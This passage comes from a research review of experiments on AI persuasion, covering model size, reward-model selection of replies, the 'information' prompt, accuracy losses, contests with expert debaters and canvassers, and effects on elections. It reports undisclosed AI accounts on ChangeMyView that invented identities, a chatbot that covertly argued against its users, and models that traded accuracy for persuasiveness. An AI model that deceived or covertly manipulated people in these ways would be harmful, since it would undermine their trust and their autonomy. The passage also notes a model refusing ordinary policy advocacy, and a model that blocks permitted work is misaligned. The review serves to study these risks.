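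Because the formula uses a logarithm, each additional 1.83 points requires ten times as much computation. With commercial models included, a tenfold increase added 1.59 points (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). But among models whose developers had each used their own post-training methods, size made no clear difference (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

| Model | Estimated computation, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
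|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The most persuasive model was one of the two smallest. The newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.15 points in this comparison, and by 3.50 when the researchers included conversations that also used a reward model. They attribute the gap to differences in post-training, since both versions are thought to be the same size. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the size of either.

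Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the 3.50-point difference between two versions of one model is larger than the 3.19 points their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The comparison with a tenfold increase is convincing, but the hundredfold comparison is too close to call, because the interval for that prediction runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 points. The difference between the two versions is also unusually large, while the curve predicts an average gain from size. Still, you can predict little about how persuasive a commercial model will be from its size.

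### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, a model learned to imitate the conversations from the first experiment that had changed people's ratings the most. In the other, the model wrote several replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table shows the persuasive effect of a small and a large open model with each method.

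| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No training in persuasion | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points. Imitation added 0.26, which is not significantly different from zero. The small Llama with the reward model was more persuasive than the large Llama without it, although training the large one took about 50 times as much computation.

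Imitation may have failed because a successful conversation may not contain a good argument. Suppose a resident wins over an undecided neighbour with a poor argument about Mill Road and fails to win over the shopkeeper with a good one. A model that imitates the successful conversation will learn the poor argument. This problem affects the reward model less, because it compares several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

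Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing resources could use such methods to make small models highly persuasive. However, the reward model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o, so the small Llama depended on a much larger model to choose each reply. The experiment doesn't show whether a small reward model would choose as well.

Commercial models benefited less from the reward model, which made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. One explanation the researchers offer is that these models produce more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

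Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Each text was neutral, written by GPT-4, or written by one of three versions of a small open model. The first version was trained on conspiracy texts. The second was then also trained to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third was further trained with rewards for preferring more persuasive arguments to less persuasive ones.

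Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version. The preference training added only 0.03. The effects also depended on participants' prior views.

These results don't show that imitation would improve an ordinary model, because the comparison model was trained on conspiracy texts. That training may have made its writing worse, and imitation may have partly repaired the damage. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text. This is surprising, given the effect of a single GPT-4o message in the British study, and suggests that this experiment was not very good at detecting persuasion. The preference training used pairs of arguments from the Anthropic data. The two arguments in a pair may have had different readers, so one could count as better just because its reader was easier to persuade.

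Cheng and You also made a small model more persuasive through training, but it was persuading another language model. Of these studies, only the British one shows a gain over ordinary models in conversations with people, and that gain came from choosing between replies.

### Eight sets of instructions

In the British study, each model also received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it to be as persuasive as it could, and the other seven each described a strategy. The effects in the table are averages across all three experiments. The last column shows the number of fact-checkable claims a model made per conversation in the third experiment.

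| Prompt | What the model had to do | Difference from the basic prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
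| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be persuasive | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The models had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points with the information prompt, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. The debate prompt did slightly better in the first set of conversations, which covered only ten issues. But the overall result fits the research on human persuasion, in which giving more evidence was one of only two choices that reliably helped.

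The result for moral reframing is more surprising. Moral reframing is close to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's advice to begin with what the audience already values, yet models told to use it were less persuasive than models given no strategy. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations and found that the models had mostly used the strategy they were given, so they did not simply ignore their instructions.

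Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may work better when people use them than when AI does. Deep canvassing, for example, comes from door-to-door campaigns in which volunteers listen to voters at length, and people may not believe that a machine cares what they think. The format may also have put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because a model that uses three of its seven turns to ask questions has only four left for arguments, and people who expect a short paid task may not want to open up.

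### What the number of claims can explain

The prompts that produced the most claims also tended to be the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density (the same as claim density). They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

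Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation is fairly clearly positive, but its strength is uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts to compare, even though thousands of people had talked to models using each one.

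The random assignment shows that the information prompt increased persuasion, but not that the additional claims did, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also sound more serious, write more or make less small talk. Any of these could persuade people, and all would tend to accompany a larger number of claims.

Other comparisons suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced 7.6 more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have made it 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Perhaps statements about how many people support a policy count as claims without giving anyone much reason to support it.

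With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the same rate per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the reward model added to their persuasiveness. The number of claims would explain more of the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Under the seven prompts other than the information prompt, the newer version made 6.5 more claims, which would account for 1.9 points of its 3.3-point lead.

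The effect of each claim also seems to vary. Compared with the basic prompt, the information prompt gained 0.41 points per additional claim in one set of conversations but only 0.16 in the third experiment, where the models made far more claims. Each additional claim may add less as the number of claims grows.

The researchers also used a statistical model to predict the number of claims in each condition of the study. They estimate that these predictions explain 44 percent of the differences in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 percent among models that their developers had post-trained. These estimates also do not establish that making more claims causes more persuasion, since a condition that changes the number of claims usually changes something else as well.

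In case the count reflected writing style more than content, the researchers also asked participants whether they felt they had learned a lot. Across prompts, the answers correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). But someone who has just changed their mind may be more inclined to say they learned something.

Even if the claims persuade people, people may not be weighing them. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, or roughly one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length, which is too fast to check any of them. People may instead treat the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong, as Petty and colleagues suspected in Chaiken's experiment.

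A better test would set the number of claims directly. Researchers could have a model argue for a lower speed limit with 3, 10 or 25 claims in texts of equal length, and make some of the claims irrelevant. If irrelevant claims persuaded people as well as relevant ones did, the number of claims would be acting as a cue.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web access rate each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and counted those that scored above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81 percent were accurate, but accuracy fell when they told models to use more information. The table gives results from the third experiment. Each cell shows the figure for the other seven prompts, then the figure for the information prompt.

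| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The reward model had a similar but smaller effect on the open models, lowering their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

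The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not hold for every way of changing a model. Among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models clearly more persuasive. Grok-3 made the most claims and had the lowest accuracy, but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate, although the two methods that increased persuasiveness most at a fixed model size both lowered accuracy.

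The exact percentages are less certain. On the same 198 messages, the automatic ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. But all of these messages came from the older GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models. The automatic checker may have made different errors on Grok-3, for example by giving low scores to obscure claims it couldn't find on the web.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, stresses in *How do AI models persuade?* that the results do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. It suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, accuracy should fall towards the end of a conversation, and fall faster on narrow issues such as the speed limit on Mill Road than on broad ones such as immigration. Another possibility is that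 asking models for evidence leads them to give precise figures, which are easier to get wrong than general statements.

To test whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found no evidence in any of the three experiments that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims.

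The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The information prompt produced an average of about nine claims per conversation in that experiment. If this model was typical, the instruction added roughly one inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. A change that small could hardly have altered the average persuasive effect, even if false claims were very persuasive. The result shows that telling this model to fabricate did not help it persuade, but not whether an invented death on Mill Road would persuade more people than an accurate statistic.

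### Combining everything

To estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions, the researchers trained a program to predict the effect of each combination of model, training, prompt and personal data. They then measured the effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, which were based on data that excluded those conversations.

| | All conversations | The 500 predicted to be most persuasive |
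|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

People who disagreed at the start had more room to move towards the model's position, which helps explain the larger effects on them.

The combined effect of 15.9 points is barely larger than the 15.5 points that GPT-4.5 achieved with the information prompt, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data. With the models available in early 2025, a campaign could therefore have got most of the possible effect by choosing a good commercial model and asking it for facts. This may not be true of later models, because further post-training by a developer can change a model's persuasiveness a lot, as the large gap between two versions of GPT-4o shows.

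### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers wanted the model to persuade. But most people use language models for advice or information, and the way a model answers can still influence them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations like these.

In the study, five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 40 questions in simulated conversations. Each question was adapted from a post on one of four Reddit forums, which covered marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, arguing back or venting. In some of the 6,000 conversations, the answering model was told to be persuasive, and in others it had only minimal instructions. Another language model labelled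 the techniques in each answer, using a list of 40.

When models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 answers still contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 69 percent of answers, followed by framing, in 34 percent. The user's style made little difference to which techniques appeared, but the topic mattered. For example, 53 percent of answers on mental health contained encouragement, compared with 20 percent overall. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more than the other models on logic and evidence, while Qwen3 relied more on emotional support.

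Poungpeth and colleagues compared these answers with 372 popular human comments on the original posts. Only 63 percent of the comments contained a technique, and only 23 percent contained a logical appeal. People more often used negative emotions and their own or other people's experiences.

The figure of almost 100 percent reflects the definition of persuasion as much as the models' behavior. In one of the researchers' examples, a student asks for help with depression, and the model replies that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. This counts as social proof, which means pointing to what other people do or experience, but it may also simply be kind. If giving a reason counts as a persuasive technique, nearly every helpful answer will use one, particularly on a forum where people ask for explanations.

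Length probably also affects the comparison with people. A model's answer is often several paragraphs long, while a popular comment may be a single line, so the answer has more chances to include at least one of 40 techniques. Cutting the texts to equal length, as Tan and colleagues did, would help show how much length matters. The labels are also less reliable for rare techniques. When two people labelled a sample of the models' answers, their agreement (kappa) was high overall, at 0.85, but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally.

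Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the models' reliance on logic and evidence may help explain why people find them persuasive and regard them as impartial. The British study gives some support to the claim about persuasion, since models were most persuasive when asked to use evidence. But the audit counted techniques in conversations with simulated users, so it did not measure changes in people's attitudes. To measure those, researchers could have people ask a model what a lower speed limit does, randomly vary how it frames an equally accurate answer, and then ask the participants what the council should do.

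## Language models and human persuaders, in experiments and in public life

The experiments in the previous section compared language models with one another or with a control group, so they did not establish whether a model persuades better than a person does. Early comparisons with people suggested that it does not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended in May 2025. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

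g = (mean result for the model − mean result for people) / standard deviation

The average g was 0.02, not significantly different from zero. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, that puts the models 0.6 points ahead.

This average does not describe a typical study, because the results differed much more than chance would explain. Many of the models were also old, with five of the 12 estimates for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and only three for models newer than GPT-4. Two estimates rest on readers' ratings of how effective a message was, which are a poor guide to how many minds it would change. The human persuaders may also have been weak. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that earlier studies used messages written by non-experts on crowdsourcing websites, whose work can be poor.

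*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard by putting Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Raters' own views tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. This connects convincingness with persuasion, but each rater gave both answers and may have wanted them to be consistent.

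### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from 2024, against people with more preparation and larger incentives. The newer models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

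In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether the partner was a person or an AI. Conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders all used the information prompt, which had worked best in the 2025 British study.

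| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

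The AI's own effect was about 12.9 points. The AI beat the debaters even though they had chosen the ten proposals, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and could win £1,000 on top of a bonus for every conversation. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

A few people might be much more persuasive than the human average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, so it could underestimate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16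 such estimates.

The AI outperformed the human persuaders on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the persuadees who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, slightly more persuadees dropped out of conversations with people than with the AI, but the AI's lead remained even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

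Some of the rules put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, although a canvasser at work could paste in prepared answers. The human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, who might listen more to a neighbour than to a champion debater.

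### Coached debaters and a slower AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the persuadee's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but this was only 1.0 point above their earlier result, a difference that could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.5 to 2.5).

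The researchers also constrained the AI to match the length and speed of the debaters' replies. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second.

| | Words per reply | Delay before a reply | Turns | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | −4.1 |
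| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | 0 |

The limits removed the AI's entire lead over the coached debaters. The comparison is still not quite even, because the constrained AI took more turns and so wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with 280 for the debaters. Per word, the debaters were at least as persuasive as the AI.

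The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. A long message has room for more claims, and a fast reply leaves the persuadee less time to think of objections. Tomaino found that people already argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI. Testing long messages that arrive slowly and short ones that arrive at once would separate the two explanations.

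### How far the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from claim density. The limits cut its average from about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation to about 12. The limits also lowered ratings by the people being persuaded. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, but their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

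Across 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variance in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Averaging over many conversations in each group removes most of the differences between individuals, so this result does not mean that counting claims would predict whether a particular person will be persuaded. The four human groups alone also gave an R² of 0.89, but with only four points, unrelated averages would fit a line that well about 6 percent of the time.

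The coached debaters do not fit the explanation very well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent, so they must have made about five. The constrained AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. For the AI, an increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with an extra 4.2 points. At the same rate on the logarithmic scale, the difference between five claims and 12 should have put the constrained AI about 3.6 points ahead of the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues' own model includes the constrained conversations, it also puts people ahead of the AI for an equal number of claims, by 1.4 points, although the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Either people persuaded more with each claim, or something that accompanied the extra claims, such as speed, accounts for part of the AI's lead.

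Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person responds to. The number of arguments may also act as a cue in itself.

Their data don't show which of these reasons is right, but other findings bear on them. If a long list helped mainly because it contained the right argument for each person, a model with personal data should be able to pick that argument and leave out the rest. Personalization added less than half a point in the 2025 study, so either this reason is not the main one or models cannot tell from such data which argument will work. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether the people being persuaded thought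 their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Both results fit with people responding to the number of claims, but also with people weighing each claim and believing those they have no time to check.

### Donations to charity

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the same charity from 2016 to 2023.

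Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act than at changing their attitudes. So for the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

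Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The three-to-one ratio is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

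Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of fractions of a pound may not be a guide to real donations. AppcoUK's own records show much larger gifts, with £824,297 collected from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more readily than money from their bank account, and canvassers in a text chat lose any advantage they get from their voice or presence. The experiment shows that the AI's lead extends from opinions to small gifts made on the spot.

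### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

In the 2026 study's longer follow-up, 2,782 persuadees from the first three experiments rated the proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect after five to ten months |
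|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

Only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The researchers gave the people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect of the AI or the canvassers.

If the effect on attitudes had kept fading as quickly as in the first month of the 2025 study, when about 60 percent of it disappeared, only about 1 percent would have been left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). The decline therefore seems to slow down, although the two studies used different models and issues. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

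Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in attitudes to policies. Linch notes that the fall in conspiracy beliefs after conversations with GPT-4 Turbo persisted for two months. The direction of the argument may matter too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but never increased it. The lack of any increase may be partly a ceiling effect.

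### Voters have to answer first

Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon (2026) reports that these conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about six minutes of conversation moved Americans by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, and some Trump supporters came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

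Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, so what matters to it is

average effect on everyone contacted = share who engage × effect on those who engage

Some American campaigns used AI agents to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents holding thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters cared about but sometimes to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. If the conversations had moved those who replied by 4 points, the average targeted voter would have moved by 0.017 × 4, or about 0.07 points. An effect of 12.9 points would have moved the average voter by only 0.22 points.

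Tadepalli calls the published experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already agreed to give the AI their attention and may not hold their views very strongly. Simon also considers persuasion easy compared with getting people's attention. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and influencing large audiences, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments tested only one part of persuasion in this broader sense, so their results don't contradict Linch's assessment.

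Tadepalli also looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because voters can't raise objections to an advertisement and get replies. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a polling error can have many causes. Tadepalli's other example is five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of which gained a real audience. These cases count against the idea that AI is already swinging elections by many points, but an effect of half a point would not be visible in them.

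*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they will accept it. Simon gives its estimate for AI as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On these figures, AI would let a campaign persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many for the same money.

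### Undisclosed accounts on ChangeMyView

Posters on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView freely offer challengers their attention by promising to respond. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts there without telling anyone. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

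For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose among them. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which the researchers had inferred from earlier posts. Others came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers had instructed the models not to prioritize ethical considerations. In 43 percent of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. The identities Linch lists include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

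The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Linch puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. That ranking does not measure the quality of the arguments alone, because ordinary members do not choose the best of 16 drafts, and most of them presumably do not invent a life story to suit each post. The released comments also do not show which model or method produced each reply. But Linch argues that the lies make the test more realistic, because people who use AI to deceive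 will not follow research ethics either.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People also pay attention to chatbots that they choose to consult. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. According to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), chatbots began to connect his background with his policies after he published a page of questions and answers on his campaign website. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes other campaigns that do the same. A voter who asks a chatbot about Lloyd is already paying attention to him, but a fuller answer might not change their vote.

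In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

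| | Change in standard deviations | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100 if the standard deviation were 30 points. That is close to the effects in the British studies, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect is too small to distinguish easily from zero with about 1,050 people in each group.

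The result may mean that people rarely discussed the policy with their chatbot, or that they did but a few passing remarks had little influence. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would solve the first problem but not the second. The open conversation also benefited from being recent, and much of its effect would probably have faded in eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But a company that runs a popular chatbot reaches all its users. Suppose it covertly moved every user by 1 point, while a campaign moved the 1.7 percent of voters who answered its texts by 21 points. Average support would rise by 1 point among the company's users, but only by about 0.36 points (0.017 × 21) among the voters the campaign texted. Hackenburg and colleagues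 similarly worry that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, doubts that persuasion depends on tricks. Binder argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, and expects AI to become far better than people at finding actions that benefit both sides. If so, people would have a reason to seek out its advice, and getting their attention would be less of an obstacle. None of the experiments described here tested this, because the researchers assigned the AI a position to defend.

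### Warnings, refusals and tests of risk

Labelling a text as AI-generated does not seem to make it much less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

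Telling people about the AI's purpose seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. One version showed people the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning helped. A campaign that wants to persuade has little reason to add such a warning, so the company that runs the chatbot would probably have to add it, or the law would have to require it.

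Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies restrict the use of its models for disinformation and false online engagement, and require that people be told when they are dealing with an automated system. They add that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour. Regulators enforcing that ban will have to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

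Companies can also train models to refuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Several leading models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it. But GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made its promotion much less effective.

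Political persuasion of the ordinary kind is harder to deal with through refusals. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that GPT-5.6-terra refused in 5 of 10 trial runs when asked to argue for a flat tax, even one that raised taxes for people on lower incomes. Politicians argue for flat taxes openly, so it is not clear that a model should refuse at all. A campaign can also repeat a refused request, so refusing half the time only delays it.

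OpenAI has measured how persuasive its models are by having contractors rate the models' arguments alongside human replies from ChangeMyView. Linch reports that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human replies, well below the 98th percentile of the undisclosed accounts. The contractors rated how convincing the arguments were, while the accounts collected deltas with the help of false identities, so the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's 2024 test found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as people, but it used single written arguments, not conversations.

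The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 study, relies on large randomized experiments. It now also measures donations, includes expert human persuaders, and checks how much of the effect remains months later. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts from the 2026 study. The institute does not allow them to share the rest, because conversations often contain personal data and anyone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model.
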